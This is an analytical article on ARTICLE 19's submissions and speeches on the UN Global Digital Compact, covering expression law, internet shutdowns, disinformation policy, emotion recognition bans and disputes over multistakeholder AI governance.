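# ARTICLE 19's submissions on the UN Global Digital Compact

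## ARTICLE 19 and how the Global Digital Compact was made

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence (AI) that United Nations (UN) member states adopted on 22 September 2024. ARTICLE 19 is an international human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression. From 2023, it tried to influence the Compact's text, mostly through written submissions and short speeches at UN consultations. After the adoption, it turned to the two AI bodies that the Compact created. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for the UN. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual UN meeting of governments and others.

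The organisation is named after article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the capitals in its name distinguish it from the article. According to its own history, *Defending expression since 1987*, ARTICLE 19 grew out of an idea of J. Roderick MacArthur, Aryeh Neier and Martin Ennals and registered in London in February 1987. Its first campaigns were for individuals. It organised the international defence of the novelist Salman Rushdie after the Iranian fatwa of 1989, and it campaigned for Zwelakhe Sisulu, a South African editor and member of its board whom the apartheid government had detained without trial. Later it began writing standards. In 1996, with the University of the Witwatersrand, it convened the experts who drew up the Johannesburg Principles on expression and national security. It also says it was instrumental in the UN's 1993 decision to appoint a Special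 Rapporteur, an independent expert, on freedom of expression. The history is a flattering source, but the organisation clearly had experience of lobbying the UN by 2023. It now has nine regional hubs, and ARTICLE 19's *About us* divides its field into the freedom to speak and the freedom to know.

### The right and its limits

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, protects everyone's freedom to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and share information and ideas in any medium and across borders. The Declaration is not binding, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a treaty in force since 1976, binds the states that joined it. The Covenant's article 19 is similarly worded and also sets out when a state may limit the right.

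The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, interpreted its protections of opinion and expression in *General comment No. 34* (2011). Freedom of opinion has no exceptions. Freedom of expression covers political argument, journalism, art, religious discourse and even deeply offensive speech, online as well as in print, and includes a right of access to information that public bodies hold. A state may restrict expression only through a law that is public, precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and does not leave officials free to restrict whatever they like. The restriction must serve one of the aims listed in the Covenant: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that it works, that no milder measure would be enough, and that the harm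 to expression does not outweigh the interest being protected. The state must prove all this, including a "direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

Suppose a web page gives the home address of a witness in a murder trial and urges readers to attack her. Under a published statute on threats, a court orders internet providers to block the page until the trial is over. The order is probably justified if providers can block only that page, because it has a basis in law, it aims to protect another person's rights, and the link between the page and the danger is plain. But providers often cannot block a single page. As ARTICLE 19 (2023) pointed out in its submission on the Compact, a provider that blocks an IP address also cuts off every lawful site that shares it. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that blocking a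 lawful site as a side effect of blocking an illegal one violated freedom of expression.

If the government instead responded to the same page by shutting down the internet nationwide for a week, its aim would be the same and a statute might even authorize it, but the measure would be disproportionate. It would silence millions of people who have nothing to do with the threat and stop some of them from calling for help, when a milder measure was available. In *Internet shutdowns* (2022), the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) concluded that governments could never justify a blanket shutdown. It accepted that a targeted shutdown of a single service might be justified, but only in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort and with prior approval from a court or another independent body. Three successive Special Rapporteurs on freedom of expression had already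 rejected even that exception.

The law on shutdowns was fairly settled before the Compact was drafted, but compliance was poor. OHCHR cites the #KeepItOn coalition of civil society groups, which recorded 931 shutdowns in 74 countries between 2016 and 2021. ARTICLE 19 therefore entered the negotiations wanting states to restate their existing duties rather than create new rights. It worried that a new text might contradict those duties.

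### From *Our Common Agenda* to adoption

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* as a set of shared principles for the digital world. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the idea to a UN panel on digital cooperation that reported in 2019 and a "roadmap" that Guterres issued in 2020. In October 2022 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators, who chair the talks and draft the text. Zambia replaced Rwanda on 10 October 2023, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*.

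Anyone could send in views until 30 April 2023. According to a United Nations letter of April 2024, the co-facilitators had received more than 550 inputs on behalf of over 6,000 entities. Between March and June 2023 they also held eight "deep dives", meetings on single topics such as data protection or AI. The advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, complained in *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) that the organisers had cut the deep dives from six hours to three and chose speakers without visible criteria. It also objected that Guterres had published his policy brief in May 2023, before the UN had analysed the submissions.

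The negotiations began with the zero draft, which the co-facilitators, Sweden and Zambia, sent to governments with a United Nations letter of 1 April 2024. States went through it on 2 and 3 May. Revision 1 followed on 15 May, with a United Nations letter that described it as drawing on input from "Member States and observers". That description did not mention civil society, though the co-facilitators continued to hold separate sessions for it until August. Revision 2 is dated 26 June.

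Revision 3, of 11 July, went out under a silence procedure, which meant the text would count as agreed unless a government objected within 72 hours, as the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) explains. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). Their objections reopened only the disputed passages. The co-facilitators had not published Revision 3, as civil society groups pointed out on 19 July in the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), so outsiders could not tell which passages these were. The DNS Research Federation (2024), a non-profit that studies the internet's naming system, described the wider community as "entirely blind" at this stage. By early September, Revision 4 was in circulation.

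World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment on non-interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the annexed Compact by consensus, meaning that no state insisted on a vote, although the Russian delegate had just said that "no one is happy with this text".

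### What a non-binding text can do

No one can take a state to court for breaking the 2024 Compact. The Compact also does not weaken any treaty, so a shutdown that violates the Covenant still violates it. Its direct effects are mostly on the UN itself, because the General Assembly can set up bodies, ask for reports and give the Secretary-General tasks. The Panel and the Dialogue both come from proposals in the zero draft.

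The indirect effects are harder to measure, and they are why organisations fight over single words. The Universal Declaration is the standard precedent. It was not binding in 1948, but states later carried many of its articles, including article 19, into treaties and national constitutions. Few UN texts have had that much influence, but nearly all supply "agreed language", wording that states have accepted once and that negotiators then reuse because a delegation has trouble objecting to a phrase it has already approved. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) records that when the co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April 2024, they told delegations they had relied on such wording where they could. At the same meeting Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, protested that the draft put more conditions on technology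 transfer than the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development plan.

ARTICLE 19 argues in the same way. In *Global Digital Compact Townhall meeting*, a speech for the organisation about the Panel and the Dialogue, Anna Oosterlinck (2025) reminded governments that they had promised in General Assembly resolution 78/213 to refrain from or cease using AI that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. That resolution is not binding either, but quoting it holds states to their own words, which is a stronger position than asking for a favour. A weak phrase is harmful for the same reason, because it becomes the starting point of the next negotiation.

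Repeating a norm can entrench it on paper without changing what governments do. The UN Human Rights Council, for example, has condemned internet shutdowns in repeated resolutions since 2016, the year the count of 931 shutdowns begins.

### Who should decide

A disagreement over who should take part in the process underlay the disputes over wording. In multistakeholder governance, civil society, companies, engineers and academics take part alongside governments, whereas in an intergovernmental process only states negotiate and decide, even if they consult others first. The Compact process was intergovernmental but included a good deal of consultation.

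Internet policy had a different tradition. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and the UN reviewed its results in 2025 under the name WSIS+20. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN meeting held every year since 2006, where all these groups discuss internet policy but negotiate no binding rules. The Secretary-General's 2023 brief proposed a new Digital Cooperation Forum, and the Freedom Online Coalition's advisers asked whether it was meant to replace the IGF. ARTICLE 19 (2024) wanted the IGF to remain the primary platform.

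One argument for the multistakeholder model is expertise. The coalition's advisers observed that delegates in New York tend to be generalists. As the blocking example shows, a diplomat who does not know that hundreds of sites may share one address can easily write a rule that takes down lawful ones. The other argument is that governments may not represent the people whom the rules affect. Governments order shutdowns and run surveillance, and someone whose connection the state has cut can hardly rely on that state to speak for them at the UN.

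Defenders of the intergovernmental model argue that it gives a small poor country the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, whereas that country would not have the same weight as the largest technology firms in an open meeting. They also argue that governments can turn promises into law and, at least in democracies, be removed by voters, while nobody elects companies or campaign groups. Open processes favour those who can afford to attend regularly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all filed submissions in 2023, and the coalition's advisers, although firm supporters of the multistakeholder model, complained that the deep dives had favoured the private sector, states and UN agencies over human rights groups. In April 2024, the G77 and China asked that any follow-up respect national sovereignty and the leadership of governments in internet policy. Russia's amendment went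 further in that direction and, according to the United Nations (2024), would have played down the role of civil society and business.

The strength of the sovereignty argument depends largely on whether a government speaks for the people concerned. It has real force from a developing democracy that faces a handful of foreign platforms, but much less from a state that blocks its critics' websites. The September 2024 vote did not decide the matter. Congo appealed to unity and Mexico objected that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations, and neither argument required defending a seat for civil society. In her March 2024 speech backing the IGF, Oosterlinck agreed with Canada that states need not choose between sovereignty and human rights. That is a fair reply to governments, but it does not address the worry about companies.

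ARTICLE 19 bases its position on companies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding 2011 standard under which firms should identify, prevent and remedy the harm they do to people's rights. It cites the NETmundial+10 guidelines on how meetings should be run. A multistakeholder conference in São Paulo issued these guidelines in April 2024 as advice on running an open process in which weaker participants are also heard, but neither they nor the Guiding Principles give anyone a vote.

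### ARTICLE 19's interventions

The organisation's main interventions up to October 2025 were:

- **April 2023:** a written submission to the open consultation, which ARTICLE 19 (2023) made public on 31 May.
- **1 March 2024:** a speech to the co-facilitators on the planned structure of the Compact, a month before the zero draft.
- **9 May 2024:** Oosterlinck's *Interactive Dialogue on the Pact for the Future, Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), a speech at the UN Civil Society Conference.
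- **September 2024:** a joint statement with other civil society groups on the adoption of the Compact, which ARTICLE 19 published on its website.
- **2025:** contributions to two stakeholder consultations on the design of the Panel and the Dialogue.
- **3 October 2025:** comments on the zero draft of the WSIS+20 outcome, summarised in CADE's *ARTICLE 19 urges stronger human rights safeguards in WSIS+20 outcome document* (2025).
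- **14 October 2025:** ARTICLE 19's *WSIS20 review Virtual Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a statement welcoming plans to make the IGF permanent and to integrate the Compact into the WSIS framework.
- **24 October 2025:** Oosterlinck's speech on the Panel and the Dialogue at a UN town hall meeting on the Compact.

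## 2023: The first submission, on free expression and AI

ARTICLE 19's 13-page submission to the April 2023 open consultation remains the organisation's fullest statement, in its own name, of what it wanted from the Compact. The submission follows the UN's themes for the consultation and covers six of them: connectivity, internet fragmentation, data protection, human rights online, "misleading content" and AI. Above all, ARTICLE 19 wanted the Compact to reaffirm that people have the same rights online as offline. It considered existing human rights law flexible enough to govern digital technology and wanted states to build that law into every part of the Compact.

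### Rights below the level of content

Few governments would openly dispute that rights apply online, but the demand is harder to meet when combined with what ARTICLE 19 calls a "full stack" approach. Reading a web page depends on a stack of technologies. The page is at the top, and beneath it are the company that hosts it, the domain name system that finds it, the internet provider, the cables and the reader's device. Lawmakers mostly regulate the top layer, above all social media. ARTICLE 19 argued that decisions at lower layers can silence or expose people just as effectively, and that engineers and manufacturers should consider human rights from the design stage onwards.

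The submission's examples come from ARTICLE 19's own casework. In Mexico, the organisation and its partners revealed the illegal use of Pegasus spyware against journalists and human rights defenders between 2019 and 2021. Rules about online content would not have stopped this, because the spyware attacked the device itself. In the Middle East and North Africa, police have searched phones for photographs and dating apps to use as evidence in prosecuting LGBTQ people. ARTICLE 19 wants designers to start from the needs of such users instead of treating them as "edge cases".

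ARTICLE 19 applied the same reasoning to connectivity. About a third of the world's population had no internet access, largely because commercial operators build networks where they expect a profit. ARTICLE 19 asked states to support small, community and non-profit networks. It also wanted governments to value connectivity for political as well as economic reasons. This affects how engineers build networks, because a dissident needs more confidentiality and anonymity than an online shopper. On data protection, it warned that some privacy laws shield companies from journalists, and that rules requiring firms to store data inside a country can make surveillance easier. Yet it recommended only that anything the Compact said on data should "centre people and communities" and follow human rights standards.

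### Shutdowns, blocking and filtering

Civil society groups recorded 187 internet disruptions in 35 countries in 2022. ARTICLE 19 asked states to commit plainly to ending full shutdowns. It accepted some blocking, provided that the block meets the tests for restricting expression, covers only content that the state may lawfully restrict, and is ordered by a court or another independent body. In some countries a ministry gives the order instead, sometimes through informal channels. ARTICLE 19 thought users should decide for themselves whether to use filters.

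The case against blocking is partly technical. Blocking a shared IP address also blocks lawful sites that use it, because the internet provider discards each request before it reaches the server that would identify the requested site. Domain name system operators and hosting companies can act against one site without affecting the others, but according to ARTICLE 19 they can only take down the whole site, including its lawful pages.

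Blocks also miss many of their targets, and people with some technical skill can get round them. They can still harm lawful sites on the same server, because the people who evade them are mostly those with a strong reason to, such as publishers of illegal material. Someone looking for a lawful site will probably assume that it has closed. However, ARTICLE 19 goes too far when it calls blocking ineffective without qualification. An imperfect block on a fraudulent shop may still protect most of its would-be customers.

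ARTICLE 19 also calls on states not to make internet providers monitor their networks for illegal content or favour some traffic over other traffic. Providers also favour some traffic for commercial reasons, for example through zero-rating, which lets customers use certain apps for free while they pay for the rest. ARTICLE 19 cites case studies from Brazil, Colombia, Kenya and Malaysia in which free WhatsApp access made people dependent on the app, and political campaigners then used it to spread disinformation. If that account is right, providers' pricing decisions contributed to a problem that governments usually try to solve by removing content.

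### "Misleading content" and information integrity

ARTICLE 19 objected to one of the consultation's themes, "introduce accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content". International human rights law contains no agreed definition of disinformation, so a law against it is unlikely to be precise. An official then decides what was misleading, and may well be someone the disputed report embarrassed. ARTICLE 19 concluded that no legislator should base a new law on the concept of disinformation. It treated hatred differently, because the Covenant already requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

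Even without an international definition, a national parliament could write a precise one. Global Partners Digital (2023), a company that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, allowed for this in its own submission. It would allow liability for misleading content that is clearly illegal, if the state can prove that the person who shared it meant to cause harm. It says no one should be liable for sharing something they did not know was misleading. ARTICLE 19's stricter position depends on a judgement about how governments will use such laws, and the organisation has relevant experience from documenting the use of cybercrime laws against free expression in East Africa and Tunisia.

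ARTICLE 19 instead proposed regulating how platforms work and leaving lawful speech alone. Content rules should cover only illegal material, exclude private messaging and news organisations, and never require general monitoring. Platforms should keep their conditional immunity from liability for what users post, because without it the state in effect makes them police speech. Regulators should require platforms to disclose how their recommender systems select what people see, limit the user data they collect, and assess their effects on human rights. Governments should support diverse media, teach media literacy and give the public access to official information.

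ARTICLE 19's research in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Indonesia and Kenya found that social media platforms had contributed to ethnic disinformation and politically motivated hatred. The organisation asked companies to employ moderators who understand the local language and politics.

In *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), a United Nations policy brief for the same 2024 summit, Guterres argued for faster action. He cited people who refused vaccines during the pandemic after seeing falsehoods online, and a 2022 survey in which 75 per cent of UN peacekeepers said false information affected their safety. He acknowledged that the key terms had no universally accepted definitions but wrote that this "should not result in inertia". The brief defines disinformation, for its purposes, as inaccurate information that is intended to deceive and is spread to do harm, and misinformation as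 inaccurate information spread in good faith. Guterres proposed a UN code of conduct for states, platforms, advertisers and news media.

Much of that code matched ARTICLE 19's own positions. In the brief, Guterres said states had adopted or considered at least 70 laws on digital platforms in four years, and warned that some had silenced lawful speech. He also accused governments of using information integrity as a pretext for targeting journalists. Like ARTICLE 19, he opposed blanket internet shutdowns and wanted transparent algorithms, independent media and better digital literacy.

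ARTICLE 19 and Guterres disagree over whether the UN should build policy on a term that states have not defined. The code would be voluntary, but Guterres meant to invite governments to implement it nationally, where a working definition could become the basis for a criminal offence. The brief acknowledges that disinformation and misinformation, which differ in intent, can be hard to tell apart in practice. It also counts messaging apps as platforms and makes recommendations to news media, while ARTICLE 19 wanted both excluded from any content regulation.

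ARTICLE 19 has the better argument on definitions, and the brief's own account of abusive laws supports it. Guterres is more persuasive on urgency, because media literacy takes years to teach and a false cure can kill within days. Some of his proposals would work faster without banning any speech, such as persuading advertisers not to fund disinformation, although an advertisers' blacklist can also ruin a lawful but unpopular publication. According to the brief, existing laws on defamation, cyberbullying and harassment have also sometimes worked without new restrictions on expression.

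### The case for banning emotion recognition

The AI section is just over a page long and contains the submission's most far-reaching prohibitions. Biometric technologies analyse physical or behavioural traits such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. ARTICLE 19 recalled its 2021 call for governments to ban their use for untargeted mass surveillance in public spaces. Such surveillance scans everyone to find a few people, so it is hard to justify as necessary and proportionate, and it removes the anonymity that many protesters rely on. ARTICLE 19's *Biometric technologies* records that the policy behind that call also sought a moratorium on all biometric technologies until governments had put sufficient safeguards in place.

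ARTICLE 19 wanted states to outlaw emotion recognition software, which is supposed to infer what a person feels, usually from the face or voice. It wanted the ban to cover conception, design and development as well as use, sale and trade across borders. For other AI, it asked for safeguards, transparency and a right to appeal and obtain redress, with outright bans ("red lines") where a technology threatens human rights. It also wanted authorities to consult the public, assess the effects on human rights and arrange independent oversight before buying or exporting such systems.

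*Emotional Entanglement* (2021), ARTICLE 19's study of 27 Chinese companies whose products serve policing, driving and education, gives the reasons for treating emotion recognition so severely. Many such products are based on the theory that people everywhere express the same few emotions with the same facial movements, which draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman's work in the 1960s. A panel that reviewed about 1,000 papers concluded that attempts to read feelings from the face alone were "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Other researchers found only weak associations between six basic emotions and the expressions that supposedly reveal them. Lauren Rhue tested two commercial programs on photographs of basketball players. One rated black players' faces as twice as angry as white players', and the other rated them as three times as angry.

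Marda and Jakubowska, writing for ARTICLE 19 and the European digital rights network EDRi, argued that people have no way to disprove what an emotion recognition system concludes about them. Someone whom a face recognition system mistakes for a suspect can prove who she is, but no document can prove that she was not angry at a particular moment. Regulation that let people appeal while developers fixed the errors would therefore not be enough, because an appeal, the main safeguard that ARTICLE 19 wants for other AI, would have no fact to check.

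Safeguards can also increase surveillance. A system at one Hangzhou school could mark sick pupils as inattentive if they put their heads on their desks. According to ARTICLE 19, the vice principal suggested that the school nurse keep a "white list" of sick pupils, which would have required health data as well as video.

A further objection to the software would grow stronger if it worked. If a camera sorts people into "suspicious" and "normal", they will learn to look "normal", and freedom of expression includes the freedom to express nothing. In an interrogation, the technology also threatens the right to silence. One Chinese company, EmoKit, cited stronger legal protections for suspects as a reason why police needed new technology.

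### The evidence and the permitted uses

Marda and Jakubowska wrote that these systems "will never do what they claim to do", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The panel mainly criticized reading faces without context, and its 2019 review predates current AI models that handle images, speech and text together. A system that took into account what a person had said, and in what situation, might do better than one that measured only the mouth and eyebrows.

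Better accuracy would not justify the security uses, though. Suppose that ten of 10,000 airport passengers are smugglers, and that a system recognises the "guilty" expression of nine of them while wrongly flagging one in ten of the other passengers. The guards then stop 999 innocent people along with the nine smugglers. Although this system performs far better than the studies above would lead one to expect, more than 99 per cent of the people it flags are innocent.

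The case for permitting emotion recognition is strongest where a mistake does little harm and nobody in authority sees the result. The emotion recognition company Affectiva began with a device like Google Glass that helped autistic people read other people's expressions. In an account of work by Shazeda Ahmed, a co-author of the Chinese study, AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera* describes cars that might warn distressed drivers as a benign use. Rosalind Picard, a founder of Affectiva, said that uses in China worried her deeply, but she asked for safeguards and did not call for a ban.

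ARTICLE 19's evidence is weakest on medical and driving uses. The 2021 study left medical applications out of its detailed analysis, yet the ban in the 2023 submission has no medical exception. ARTICLE 19's treatment of driving is also unclear. Marda and Jakubowska distinguish emotion recognition from devices that infer a physical state, such as heart rate monitors, and a drowsiness alarm seems to belong with those devices. But the study lists "sleepy" next to "suspicious" among the labels that discourage free expression. The study's concern about function creep, the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose, is fair. In 2019, the Chinese group Ping An showed that it intended to use driver monitoring for insurance assessments as well as safety.

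The case for a ban is convincing where police, employers or schools act on the result, but much less so where the person being assessed controls the device and can ignore the result. Banning conception and development would also stop research that could show whether the technology can work. The study's glossary lists "spoken or typed words" as possible inputs, so the ban, read literally, might cover ordinary chatbots that respond to a user's mood.

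### How far the law has followed

The European Union has banned some uses of emotion recognition. Marda and Jakubowska complained that the proposed AI Act put most emotion recognition in the low or minimal risk categories and only required developers to tell people about it. The final Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke (2026) compiled, prohibits the marketing and use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and the amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged.

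Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system recognises emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains. The ban covers recruitment and probation periods, according to Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, but it applies only to systems that use biometric data such as facial expressions or voice patterns. It therefore seems not to cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of her emails.

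Police interrogations and border checks, two of the uses that most alarmed ARTICLE 19, are also outside the ban. The Act classes emotion recognition there as high-risk, so it is legal under certain conditions. The 2026 amendments postponed those conditions until 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. EDRi (2026) criticised the amendments for delaying obligations and weakening transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act permits may still be unlawful under data protection rules. But the emotion recognition ban does not stop a European company from designing such a system or exporting it to a foreign police force.

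The Act also restricts biometric surveillance only in part. It bars police from identifying people remotely in real time in public spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases. The ban does not cover identification from recorded footage.

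Lawmakers are still willing to add prohibitions. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Santiago (2026) reported in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* that California was pursuing a statewide ban on these tools in workplaces. Neither the EU nor California has adopted ARTICLE 19's view that emotion-reading technology is unacceptable everywhere.

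### The September submission on AI

In September 2023 ARTICLE 19 made a second submission, to the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN was convening to advise on global AI governance. ARTICLE 19 proposed that the body make human rights one of its main themes and offered a ten-point plan. The plan covers free expression in more detail than the AI section of the Compact submission. ARTICLE 19 argued that automated moderation often misses nuance and removes lawful posts, so it must meet the same tests as any other restriction on expression. It also warned that AI can expose journalists' anonymous sources and produce material for blackmail. It said newsrooms should regulate their own use of AI, because governments might take that use as a pretext for controlling the press.

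Several of ARTICLE 19's recommendations would make it easier to hold the owners of AI systems to account. Developers of high-risk systems should enter them in a public register, and users should publish a human rights impact assessment before deploying them. People whose rights a system violates should be able to complain, have someone represent them and obtain a remedy.

The last point is a full ban on emotion recognition, on using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits, and on "all types of remote biometric identification". This is broader than the April demand, which concerned untargeted surveillance. It is also hard to reconcile with the plan's second point, which would allow surveillance of specific people on reasonable suspicion. Police who use a face recognition camera to look for one named suspect might satisfy the second point but would violate the last.

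The Compact submission proposed no new UN body for AI. It asked states to regulate AI under existing human rights law and did not discuss which international institution should oversee states. The idea of new global arrangements was already circulating. In June, Guterres (2023) spoke of an accord on the global governance of AI alongside the Compact in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*. By September, ARTICLE 19 wanted the international advisory group to draft safeguards for national AI strategies, develop complaint mechanisms and define which systems are unacceptable, although the group could only make recommendations.

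## 2024: Comments on the drafts and the adopted text

In 2024 ARTICLE 19 commented on the Compact in two short speeches and in letters it signed with other groups. Much of this repeated its 2023 submission. The new demands mostly concerned who should govern AI and which technologies states should stop using altogether.

### The speeches of March and May

Oosterlinck (2024) delivered *Global Digital Compact Informal Consultations with stakeholders* on 1 March, before there was a draft to criticise. She asked that the IGF remain the primary platform for internet governance and that the multistakeholder model apply to all relevant areas of digital governance, including AI. Engineers, companies and campaigners had long helped to run the internet, so there she was asking governments to leave things as they were. The request about AI was more ambitious because AI had no comparable tradition. She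 also warned against duplicating work already under way at the UN and elsewhere.

The zero draft, a month later, would have committed states to uphold "multistakeholder cooperation" in maintaining the internet. On 9 May Oosterlinck asked for "cooperation" to be replaced with "governance" or "approach". A ministry that drafts a rule on domain names and invites engineers to comment on it is cooperating with them, but under multistakeholder governance the engineers would help write the rule. Two organisations had made the same request before ARTICLE 19: Global Partners Digital in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), dated 18 April, and the Internet Society in its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), dated 26 April.

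In March Oosterlinck had asked states not to undermine encryption. In May she went further and asked for strong protections for end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, and the company carrying it cannot hand its contents to anyone. Some governments resist promising such protections because the encryption that shields a journalist's source from a hostile government also stops police with a warrant from reading a kidnapper's messages.

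### The refrain-or-cease commitment

Another new demand in the May speech was that states refrain from using digital technologies that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. Oosterlinck was borrowing from resolution 78/213, the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), in which the Assembly called on states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI applications that cannot be operated in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The call applies "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place, making it a conditional moratorium. Czechia initiated the resolution and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN General Assembly adopts the first resolution on human rights* (2023).

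The UN General Assembly repeated the call on 21 March 2024 in resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote (UN News, 2024). This version of the call omits the words about safeguards, so it looks stricter, but it covers only non-military AI.

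Neither resolution names a forbidden system or specifies who decides which systems are impossible to operate lawfully. ARTICLE 19 believes that no safeguard could make emotion recognition lawful, so it reads the text as requiring governments to stop using the technology. A government that thinks a court order and an accuracy test would be enough could accept the same text and keep using emotion recognition.

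ARTICLE 19 and eight other groups welcomed the March resolution in a joint statement and urged states to carry the commitment into the Compact. They also wanted outright bans on emotion recognition and gender detection. They criticised the exclusion of military AI, partly because many systems have both civilian and military uses and the resolution includes no test for telling the two apart. Oosterlinck's May version was broader than either resolution because it applied to all digital technologies, so it would cover spyware whether or not it used AI.

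### Revision 3 and the July joint brief

Some states had already objected to Revision 3 by 19 July, when civil society groups published their joint brief. ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and 36 other organisations and individuals signed it. The signatories evidently had a copy of the unpublished text, because the brief cites it by paragraph, but groups without contacts who could share the text were unable to comment on it.

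One complaint concerned OHCHR's advisory role. The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to propose a Digital Human Rights Advisory Service that would give governments and companies practical guidance on request. In Revision 1, states supported such a service within OHCHR. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* records that in Revision 2 they only took note of OHCHR's efforts to provide advice, "within existing resources". The signatories feared that without the service, OHCHR's existing guidance on technology would go unused. The adopted text acknowledges an advisory service but leaves it dependent on voluntary funding.

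The signatories also objected to a narrower role for the IGF. Revisions 1 and 2 described it as a place to discuss "public policy issues related to the Internet", whereas Revision 3 mentioned only "Internet governance issues". A debate on AI fits the earlier wording more easily. The signatories' legal argument is less convincing, because they cited a 2015 General Assembly resolution under which managing the internet covers both technical and public policy issues. If it does, the IGF's supporters can read "Internet governance issues" as covering both too.

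The signatories' objection to the word "reliable" was the weakest in the brief. They called it a novel description of the internet that governments might use to justify more state intervention. But the word was already in Revision 1, which the Internet Society had analysed in May. It also appears in resolution 78/213, and Oosterlinck herself had asked for a "reliable" internet in March.

They made a stronger case about the AI life cycle. Revision 3 referred to different stages of a technology's life in different places, sometimes only to its use. A rule about use binds the police force that operates a surveillance system but may not bind the company that designed and sold it. The signatories recommended the list of eleven stages in resolution 78/265, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The adopted Compact contains exactly that list, which includes sale and procurement but not export,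 a stage Oosterlinck had asked for in May.

The signatories also opposed moving digital policy to New York, where Revision 3 proposed a new coordination office. For 20 years, much of the discussion had taken place in other UN institutions and in open forums. Civil society groups face considerable restrictions on access to the UN in New York, and the signatories expected groups and governments from poorer countries to lose most from the move. The draft invited civil society to endorse the compact, and the signatories asked how it could endorse a text that only states had negotiated.

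### The case for new bodies and state-led talks

Supporters of new UN machinery could reply that the existing forums were not designed for AI. The IGF hosts discussions but does not assess scientific evidence. In resolution 78/265 the Assembly recognised that developing countries face particular difficulty in keeping pace with AI. A government without its own AI institute would gain from an assessment that did not come from a rival state or a company with a product to sell. The zero draft also presented international governance as a way to avoid overlap between AI initiatives, whereas critics feared it would create overlap. Even the July signatories accepted that new mechanisms might help to win states' support.

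As for New York, nearly every government already has diplomats there, so a small state need not pay for another delegation.

The hard-line argument for letting states negotiate is based on "Internet sovereignty", the idea that a state should have complete control over its digital ecosystem. Russia and China promoted this idea, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. It would leave little room for outside scrutiny. A milder argument is that stakeholders disagree and somebody has to decide between them. The technology industry association CCIA (2024), for example, shared the civil society groups' worry about duplicate bodies, but its priorities included the free flow of data across borders, while the groups wanted stronger accountability for large technology companies. Governments can choose between such demands and then have to carry out the result.

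None of this required keeping Revision 3 from the public. The talks had continued after the co-facilitators published the earlier revisions, although diplomats can sometimes make concessions more easily in private.

### How the AI clauses changed

The zero draft the United Nations circulated in April was far more specific about AI than the adopted text. The Panel would have reported every six months, given early warning where necessary, and supported common definitions and methods of assessment. An annual dialogue would have brought together experts from civil society, universities, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes. Among other tasks, the dialogue would have promoted standards for non-military AI that were compatible with human rights law. A global fund for AI was to start in 2025 with a target of $100 million.

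Revision 1 extended the Panel's remit to other emerging technologies and replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group". Digital Watch records that Revision 2 reversed both changes and removed the work on definitions and methods.

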